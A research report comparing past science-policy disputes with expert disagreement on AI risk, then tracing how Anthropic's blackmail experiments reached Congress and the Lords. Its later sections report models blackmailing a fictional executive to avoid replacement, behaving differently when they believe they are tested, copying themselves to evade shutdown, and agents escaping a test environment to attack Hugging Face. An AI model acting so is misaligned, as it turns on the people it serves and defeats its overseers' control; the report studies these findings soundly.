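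According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci opened the hearing by telling the Harvard delegation to spell out its abbreviations because most people in the room were laypeople. He asked why anyone would do such experiments in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. After a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. It covered only P3 and P4 work, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, though Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work. *Current Opinion* was published by a left-wing scientists' group that opposed the laboratory, but its account of the vote is more specific. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

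The council also created a citizens' board to study the risk. In August Cambridge's city manager rejected filling it with supporters and opponents of the research. Its members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions. Vellucci still wanted a ban, but he lost and joined a unanimous vote for the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The ordinance prohibited P4 work and set up a permanent city committee to oversee the laboratories.

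Public pressure in Cambridge began with a demand for a ban but led to rules close to the experts' own. The city was unusual in having two leading research universities and dissenting scientists who could explain the dangers to residents. Its additional restrictions still affected researchers. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that the ordinance forbade experiments the NIH allowed.

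Critics of Asilomar argue that its organisers made agreement possible by leaving out the questions people disagreed about most. The Boston chapter of Science for the People had told participants in an open letter that decisions about the research required public involvement. The conference statement dealt almost entirely with containment and left aside who should choose the research and whether anyone should use the methods to alter human beings. Twenty-five years later, many of the conference's leaders met again and agreed that it had succeeded only because of this narrow focus on safety, according to an article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Berg later wrote, as quoted in *Trust in Science*, that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

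Some absences from Asilomar support the criticism. Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not there. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hurlbut, Saha and Jasanoff use the term "mythic construct" for the version of Asilomar that scientists now hold up as a model. But even if the scientists wanted to keep control, that does not make the containment rules bad. The narrow focus probably helped them agree in four days, and it left other people to raise the remaining questions later.

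Congress considered several bills in the 1970s but passed none, which left scientists largely in charge nationally. But Scheffler found that about ninety communities in Greater Boston had adopted their own rules by 2024, mostly in response to companies. In 1980 the biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge partly because the city had already been through its dispute over the research, while neighbouring cities remained unpredictable. Some scientists now credit the 1976 hearing with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology, according to GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). Harvard and MIT were surely a bigger attraction, but the early public conflict did not drive the industry away.

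### Nuclear winter

A nuclear war would set fire to cities and forests, and the smoke might block enough sunlight to cool the planet. Paul Crutzen and John Birks published the first calculations of the loss of light in 1982. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) describes how the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco realised that temperatures could fall severely and coined the term "nuclear winter". He worked out the consequences with the astronomer Carl Sagan and three NASA scientists, and their paper became known as TTAPS after their surnames.

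In the main scenario of the 1983 paper "Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions", a war with 5,000 megatons of explosives lowered temperatures in the interior of the northern continents to below −20°C for weeks. The paper also reported that as little as 100 megatons, if used on cities, might cause a dangerous chill. Its model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without winds to move the smoke or oceans to supply heat.

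Carl Sagan, already famous as a television presenter, described the nuclear winter theory on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with more than 20 million readers. *Science* had already accepted the paper but did not publish it until 23 December, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. A large group of scientists had also reviewed a draft in private that spring, before Sagan took the theory to the public. The day after the *Parade* article appeared, he and his colleagues opened a conference in Washington, which they had organised to attract as much public and political attention as possible, according to All Our Yesterdays' *October 30, 1983* (2023).

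Sagan immediately used the calculation to argue for arms cuts. In *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) pointed out that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities with at least 100,000 people, so the superpowers had far more weapons than deterrence could require. In *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, an article for *Foreign Affairs* that winter, he called for rapid cuts to fewer than 1,000 warheads worldwide. He began the article by acknowledging that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than claims with less at stake.

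Critics said he had not met this standard. The *Science* paper left important details of the model to a longer report that was still in preparation, so readers could not check them. The Independent Institute, in a hostile account, says Sagan "scooped" his own paper and had briefed public officials beforehand. Sagan did act as an advocate, but that has no bearing on whether the calculation was right, which had to be tested with better models.

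Those models began to appear within a few years. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, published results from a three-dimensional model that included winds and the heat stored in the oceans. The model produced summer cooling of roughly 10°C over northern land, which they compared to autumn rather than winter. They thought a global apocalypse very unlikely but warned that much smaller changes could ruin harvests. The original team also reported milder cooling in 1990. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found severe cooling that lasted for years. Researchers still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise.

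Early estimates of ozone loss had also fallen, but the Antarctic measurements strengthened the case for that theory. Only a nuclear war could provide comparable evidence for nuclear winter.

The article reached a public that was already alarmed. Robock recalled on Science Friday that there had been huge demonstrations against nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, Powell (2023) counts the *Parade* article as one of two media events that drew attention to nuclear war that autumn. In November about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. No one can say how much of any later change in mood was due to Sagan.

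There is some evidence that the theory of nuclear winter reached national leaders. Ronald Reagan mentioned it in a 1985 interview and compared it to a nineteenth-century summer ruined by a volcanic eruption. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War* (2016) argues that the theory was influential because it came from scientists rather than military officials or policy specialists.

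None of this shows that the theory changed a decision. Reagan had already expressed a horror of nuclear war. Gorbachev was speaking long afterwards about a policy he wanted to be remembered for, and he also had strong economic reasons to end the arms race. The Pentagon reported on nuclear winter in 1985 at the request of Congress. It accepted that the effect was possible but argued that this strengthened the case for existing policies, including missile defence. This resembles the symbolic use of research that Boswell described. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to eliminate one class of missiles, but each kept more than 20,000 warheads.

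### What the comparison can and cannot show

| | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who raised the alarm** | Two chemists, then campaigners | Scientists in and near the field | Five scientists, with Sagan as spokesman |
| **Science at the time of the response** | Mechanism widely accepted in 1978, no observed loss; cause of the hole open in 1987 | Hazard hypothetical | Size of the cooling in dispute |
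| **What the public did** | Gave up CFC sprays, later joined campaigns | Little before the guidelines; packed hearings in Cambridge | Protested against nuclear weapons before and after |
| **Cost of the remedy** | Low for sprays, moderate for other uses | Delays and safer laboratories | Most of both superpowers' arsenals |
| **What officials adopted** | US ban in 1978, treaty in 1987 | NIH guidelines in 1976, Cambridge ordinance in 1977 | No rule based on the theory |
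| **Highest policy response** | Adopted rule, later enforced | Adopted rule | Public statement |

The cases show that officials can adopt binding rules before the science is settled. Public alarm is not always necessary, since the NIH acted mainly on scientists' advice. A frightened public and a famous scientist may also not be enough to produce a rule. One example is enough to support each of these claims.

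Three examples cannot show how common such cases are or how much expert agreement or public alarm contributed to each. Officials acted where the remedy was fairly cheap and much of industry or the laboratories could accept it, but not on nuclear winter, where the remedy meant giving up most of their nuclear weapons. This fits the Brazilian experiment, in which the successful policy was cheap and uncontroversial. But nuclear winter also differed from the other cases because the evidence was weaker and the governments concerned were rivals, and three cases are too few to separate these explanations.

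The selection is also biased, because all three disputes are famous and historians rarely write about warnings that nobody noticed. Andersen and colleagues mention one that almost went unnoticed. In 1975 the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed that CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, but few scientists or environmental authorities supported his warning. Governments limited CFCs to protect ozone, and it was 2007 before they sped up the phase-out of a related group of chemicals mainly to protect the climate.

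## How do experts reach agreement about AI risk, and how much agreement is there?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys think catastrophic risk deserves attention and want more research on safety. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and well-informed people's estimates can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Atmospheric scientists found the cause of the ozone hole by flying instruments through it, but nobody can yet run an equivalent test for AI risk. Anyone who wants to know what experts think therefore has to rely on surveys, panels, official assessments and organised debates, all of which can mislead.

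### How scientists come to agree

Scientists usually reach agreement by checking one another's work. One laboratory reports a result, and others repeat the experiment with methods they already trust. Reviewers look for errors before publication, and critics do so afterwards. Early in a dispute, anyone with a relevant degree may comment, but by the end scientists listen mainly to those who have worked on the problem themselves.

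The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which replication did not settle a scientific dispute. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars had picked up gravitational waves, the ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. Other groups built similar detectors and saw nothing, but Weber could reply that their detectors were not good enough. Physicists could not tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and they could not know that without a working detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. Laser builders avoid it because everyone can see whether a laser burns a hole in something.

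By the mid-1970s nearly all the physicists in the field had rejected Weber's signals. Collins argued that the experiments alone could not have settled the question, and that physicists also relied on judgements about who was competent. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that they had ordinary scientific reasons for rejecting the signals. Critics had found a mistake in Weber's computer program, and he had reported matching signals from two detectors whose clocks turned out to be about four hours apart. These are good reasons, but physicists still had to decide how much they counted against Weber. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015, with far more sensitive instruments.

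People who test AI models for misalignment face a similar regress. If they find no deception, the model may be honest or the test may be poor. If they do find deception, their scenario may have provoked it. They have no independent measure of the model's dispositions with which to check the test.

An outsider can also look for agreement without judging the experiments. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman (2010) mapped which papers on a disputed question cited which others, and measured how sharply the network split into clusters. Rival camps tend to cite their own members, so a dispute shows up as strong divisions, which weaken as the camps come to agree. They found this pattern in research on whether smoking causes cancer and on whether coffee does. But the method could mistake specialisation for a dispute, because papers on different aspects of a problem also form clusters. It would work badly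 for AI risk at present because companies and non-profits publish many of the important results outside journals, and the literature is only a few years old.

### What AI risk lacks

AI researchers have no shared measure of what they are forecasting. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already existed and 3.9% said nobody could ever build it. About a quarter thought AI could already speed up its own development with little human help. The respondents disagreed about what AI can already do, even though most of them could try the same systems.

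AI systems also change faster than researchers can check each other's results. A virologist can send a colleague a sample of the same virus, but an AI company may alter a model without notice or withdraw it within a year. A second team may then have to repeat the experiment on a different model, and if the result differs, nobody can tell whether the first team made a mistake.

Finally, experts have no past AI catastrophes to count, whereas insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from the number of houses that burn. Cybercrime offers some comparable history, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that misalignment and dangerous capabilities have no historical base rates, which makes estimates of those risks especially hard to calibrate.

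### Surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The latest round dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of the responses.

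In the latest round of a survey of AI researchers, the median probability given for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18%. A year earlier, the median was 5% among the 2,778 researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The latest answers varied widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania concluded that the field "can't agree on anything", noting that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%.

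Newspapers tend to simplify the survey question that experts answered. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the question also covered outcomes in which people survive under the permanent control of machines.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that in the 2023 round, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of more than 10%, depending on the wording. On a different question, about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, 38% gave a chance of at least 10%.

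The effect on dates is much larger. In the latest round, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Many respondents probably had no settled forecast and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind.

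Nine out of ten people invited did not answer, and they may have differed from those who did. The survey team also thinks staff of frontier companies were underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew names. Smaller surveys that people choose to join can give very different results. The AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting advanced AI soon, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that respondents to its own forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task.

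Some experts decline to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put it at 60–80%, others said the evidence was very weak, and another group said nobody knew enough to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A median estimate leaves out the last group, whose position may be the most defensible.

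A researcher can also put the chance of extinction as high as one in ten and still worry more about other harms, such as deepfakes. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern.

To find out why researchers disagree about AI risk, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and believed developers could switch off a misbehaving system. People in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

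Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the theory that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and those less familiar with it tended to be less concerned. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

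Field's data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so the concern may have come first. When Field gave respondents short readings about AI risk, they barely changed their minds. His sample also included fewer than a dozen safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

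### Delphi panels

Surveys collect opinions that people may have formed in a few seconds. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and then answer again. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most famous member of the panel, and answering again lets them correct misunderstandings.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was by 2030. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures. The highest average estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4) for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.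 The average estimates for both fell to 12% when the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

In this study, an outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion, or severe damage to democratic institutions. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already cost more than that in a year. The 21.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of extinction. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

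The choice of experts may also have raised the figures. Some participants nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they claimed to know about. People who specialise in a danger often think it serious, which may be why they specialised in it. A fifth of the panel dropped out before the final round, and if dissenters were more likely to leave, that round would show more agreement than existed across the full panel.

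The experts agreed most on who should act. The team counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. For most risks, the panel reached consensus by this strict rule that companies developing general-purpose AI bear high responsibility. It also rated the responsibility of governments and regulators highly. The team did not apply the rule to the probability estimates, and experts "diverge sharply" in how much probability they gave to catastrophe.

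The panel did not agree on which risks were most concerning. Each expert chose three of the 24 risks as top concerns. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and two others (21.6% each). If everyone had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk, so experts chose the leading concern only about twice as often as chance would predict.

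### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that attended the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 commissioned a shared assessment of the science. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK government provides the secretariat. About 100 experts contribute to the report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025 and second in February 2026. A writing team drafts the chapters from published research. An advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN comments on the drafts, as do invited reviewers from companies and civil society, but the writers keep control of the text.

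The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, lets experts register themselves as reviewers of its reports, and government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This process is slow, and countries with an interest in the wording can weaken it, but a government finds it harder to reject a sentence it has already approved. Governments do not approve the AI report line by line, so its text is more independent but less binding on its readers.

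The AI report mostly describes disagreement in words, without a vote or a count of how many researchers hold each view. It might note that some researchers consider a scenario plausible and others do not, but readers cannot tell whether the minority is a tenth of the field or nearly half of it.

The 2026 edition defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously for longer. It also notes that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers. It reports that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is.

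An annual report soon goes out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts. Anyone who cited the report's February edition that autumn was citing an assessment written before the attack, although the attack did not meet the report's strict definition of loss of control.

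### Structured disagreement

Other projects bring opponents together to find out exactly where they differ. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies prediction, has done the most work of this kind. In its 2022 tournament on existential risks, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

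In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

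Saeri and colleagues hope that such collaborations might resolve disagreements that their Delphi panel could not. This experiment gives little reason to expect that, although it involved few people and ended before the most striking developments in AI. Even the sceptics gave the institute a median probability of 30% for severe harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon serious harm might come and whether people would have time to respond.

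Answers to forecasting questions can be misread. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts called LEAP, and it asked members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress and later corrected it, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that progress would be rapid could still answer 23% if she expected only 23% of the panel to say so.

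A more informal attempt at agreement came from two opposing sides, each of which had published an influential account of AI's future. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent systems push people aside and exterminate them by the mid-2030s, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can control it by ordinary means.

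In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that nobody has solved misalignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They supported transparency, audits and more government capacity to follow the industry. They also agreed that very advanced AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They identified what they would do under uncertainty, but did not resolve their main dispute over how fast such systems will arrive and change the world.

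The figures from these exercises look contradictory partly because they answer different questions.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 (AI Impacts) | Extinction or permanent loss of human power, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Delphi panel, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost or equivalent by 2030, from dangerous capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
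| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | Median 0.38% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | The same | Median 0.12% |

### How many opinions is a hundred signatures?

Campaigners often show agreement by collecting signatures, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023 for its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. A long list of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems if the signatories got their beliefs from the same papers or from one another.

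Statisticians can put a number on this. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate a quantity, their errors have the same variance *s*², and the errors of any two of them correlate at *r*. The variance of their average is then *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* fully independent experts it would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions to which the group is equivalent:

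*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 experts and *r* = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so they count as about 4.8 independent opinions. A thousand experts would count as 4.98, and no number of experts could count as more than 1/*r*, which is 5. The value of 0.2 is illustrative. Nobody has measured *r* for AI experts, which would require knowing how wrong they were. At *r* = 0.05, the 100 experts would count as about 17.

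If *r*, the correlation between experts' opinions, is much above zero, adding people from a different background helps more than adding people from the same one. Two groups of 50, with *r* = 0.2 within each group and no correlation between the groups, are worth about nine independent opinions, almost twice as many as one group of 100. A joint statement by a few people who usually disagree can therefore be better evidence than one signed by many allies.

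Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. He acknowledges that their answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect training data that includes the published surveys of experts. A reader who takes the models' 10% as confirmation of the researchers' 10% might therefore be counting the same opinion twice.

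### What experts agree on

Experts broadly support taking the risks seriously and studying them. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more safety research. Hanania's claim that the field agrees on nothing is therefore too strong, although experts do disagree about how likely the risks are.

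Experts also tend to worry about what people will do with AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% said the spread of false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, according to Portfolio. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% of respondents to the Cybernews survey named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, more than chose harm to the economy and institutions or misalignment.

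This is agreement in opinion but not expert consensus, which requires competent people to have examined the evidence. Most of Field's respondents had not studied the arguments about loss of control. One could count only specialists in AI safety, just as other fields rely on the people who did the work, but this has the same problem as the Delphi panel. A researcher who thinks catastrophic AI is a fantasy has little reason to spend a career on it, so the people who know the arguments best are mostly people who found them convincing. By contrast, some of the physicists who built detectors to check Weber's claim expected to refute it.

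### Why experts divide

The concerned side argues that companies are building systems that are increasingly good at pursuing goals, and that no one knows how to make sure those goals are the intended ones. For almost any goal, a capable system would do better if it kept running and acquired resources. The Hindustan Times explainer notes that models in laboratory tests have already taken steps to avoid being shut down, such as trying to copy themselves to another server. If such a system became much more capable than people, people might not get a second chance to correct it. A malicious person might also use AI to design a virus.

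Many sceptics doubt that current methods will lead to systems of that kind. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing approaches could produce AGI. One wrote that language models have broad knowledge but lack the depth to create new knowledge, and that they have no motives of their own. On this view, making a tool more intelligent does not make it autonomous. These answers predate the models of 2026, but 52.4% of respondents in the Cybernews survey still thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

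Several of Field's respondents also objected that forecasts of dangerous AI often extend a graph of past progress, which they considered unscientific. One pointed out that extending the trend in transistor size the same way would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Trends do end, but a trend alone cannot show when, so the objection applies equally to forecasts that progress will stop soon.

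Sceptics also say the evidence for catastrophe consists of stories. Another respondent complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Laboratory experiments can show what a model does in an artificial scenario, but they don't show that it would seize power outside one. The attack on Hugging Face weakens the claim that AI systems only do what their users want, since, according to SMARTmania, the agents were trying to find out how their test was scored. A sceptic could still reply that people had given the agents a test to pass, and that poor security explains the rest.

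Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed sceptical case, which allows for AI becoming very capable. They distinguish what a system can do from what happens once people use it. They argue that hospitals, banks and armies adopt new tools slowly because mistakes can have serious consequences, and that this gives people time to notice failures. Power also depends on money, equipment and legal authority as well as intelligence, so a very capable system would not automatically be powerful. They would rather make society more resilient, for example through better cyberdefence, than restrict AI to a few approved companies, because that restriction might concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. Those more concerned about AI risk reply that competition may push companies and governments to hand over control faster than is prudent.

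Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think extinction is the wrong danger to discuss. One of Field's respondents said the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another feared slow damage from false news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Someone with this view may think extinction is unlikely and still want strict regulation.

Experts' disagreements about policy do not follow neatly from their disagreements about risk. AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Cybernews found more support for restraint in October 2026, with nearly 40% in favour of slowing the most powerful models and 15.7% in favour of a temporary halt. But Cybernews used a much smaller sample and asked a different question, so the two surveys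 cannot show how far opinion has moved.

Even a low estimate of AI risk can support regulation if it assumes that governments will act. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Most surveys ask for a probability without specifying what governments will do. A reader of Hanania's article commented that some optimists may expect governments to restrict the technology in time. If an official cited those optimists' low estimates as a reason not to act, the estimates would no longer apply.

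## What happens to a disputed AI safety result once officials cite it?

Legislators who cite disputed AI safety results seem to use them mainly to illustrate worries and proposals they already have, and tend to leave out the conditions that produced the results. This happened with two findings. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models in a fictional office had blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. In 2023 an MIT class reported that chatbots could help people with no scientific training towards obtaining a pandemic virus. Critics attacked both studies' methods. Later trials found little sign that the chatbots then available helped much with biological weapons, though the trials were too small to rule it out. The blackmail result is harder to check, because nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use would meet a similar situation.

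### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic first described the test in May 2025, in the technical report for its model Claude Opus 4. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. The emails implied that a new system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values.

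In June Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies in a similar scenario. Each model played an email assistant that an executive planned to shut down. The researchers ran the main version 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the original scenario, and in a version adapted for it the rate was 9%.

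The experiment measured how often models chose blackmail in one situation. For 96 cases in 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 90% to 98%, but that range describes only what would happen if someone ran the same text again. The chance of blackmail in ordinary use also depends on how often models meet such situations, which the experiment could not measure.

The researchers said much of this themselves. They reported that they had seen no such behaviour in real use, and that they had deliberately closed off milder options so that the model had to choose between failing and doing harm. They also acknowledged that placing the affair next to the shutdown plan in a short set of emails might have made the model more likely to connect the two.

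The study did include a control, in which the emails contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between the model's goal and the company's, and no model blackmailed anyone. In another variation, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If these statements reflect what drives the model, laboratory tests could understate the danger. But a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show how it reached a decision, so the comparison is only suggestive.

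Headlines were too short to include most of this. In May, the BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". In June, VentureBeat's headline reported an "up to 96% blackmail rate against executives", which could suggest that the executives were real.

### From the laboratory to Congress and the Lords

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified about the finding to a House committee on competition with China, according to the transcript published by the US House of Representatives (2025). He said that Claude had attempted blackmail "in some scenarios", that the situation was extreme and experimental, and that the company had not seen the behaviour in the real world. He also said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested.

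Clark used the result to argue that the government should build up its capacity to test models for this kind of risk and tighten controls on chip exports. He justified the export controls on the grounds that the United States could manage the danger at home but not in China. The experiment provides no evidence about whether China would manage it badly, and limits on Chinese developers would also help an American company that competes with them.

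Clark's caveats began to disappear once members asked questions. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, raised a more extreme version of the test, in which Alex could let Kyle die. Anthropic's researchers had described this version as extremely contrived. Krishnamoorthi asked whether Alex had chosen to save itself and "essentially, kill the human". Clark replied that the company tests models in edge cases and that the models sometimes take actions it then needs to study. Krishnamoorthi took that as a yes, and Clark said "Correct". Although Krishnamoorthi added "in this case", the exchange reduced a result that varied between models and runs to a single event.

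Neal Dunn, a Republican, was more careful. He stressed twice that he was describing an experiment, then said he was concerned that his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better". In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the commentator Zvi supported publishing the research but pointed out that publication was no reason to stop worrying. He thought Clark had played down the danger throughout the hearing.

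The finding reached the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, when the Conservative peer Lord Goldsmith argued for a ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to control it (Hansard, 2026). He said that people had "already had a glimpse of what losing control looks like", and gave the example of an Anthropic system that tried to blackmail "its managing engineer" when it learned that it would be shut down. He said this happened "in an experiment", but did not mention that the company and the engineer were fictional or that the testers had removed the milder options.

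Three weeks later the Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lovkush, in *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, quotes the Bishop of Hereford as saying that "early experimental examples of super AI" had threatened to blackmail "their programmers". The models in the experiments were ordinary commercial chatbots, and none had threatened a programmer. The bishop had probably not read the study. Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt, the peers who opened the two debates, each thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support (Hansard; Hansard, 2026, 29 January), but that does not show that ControlAI supplied the blackmail example.

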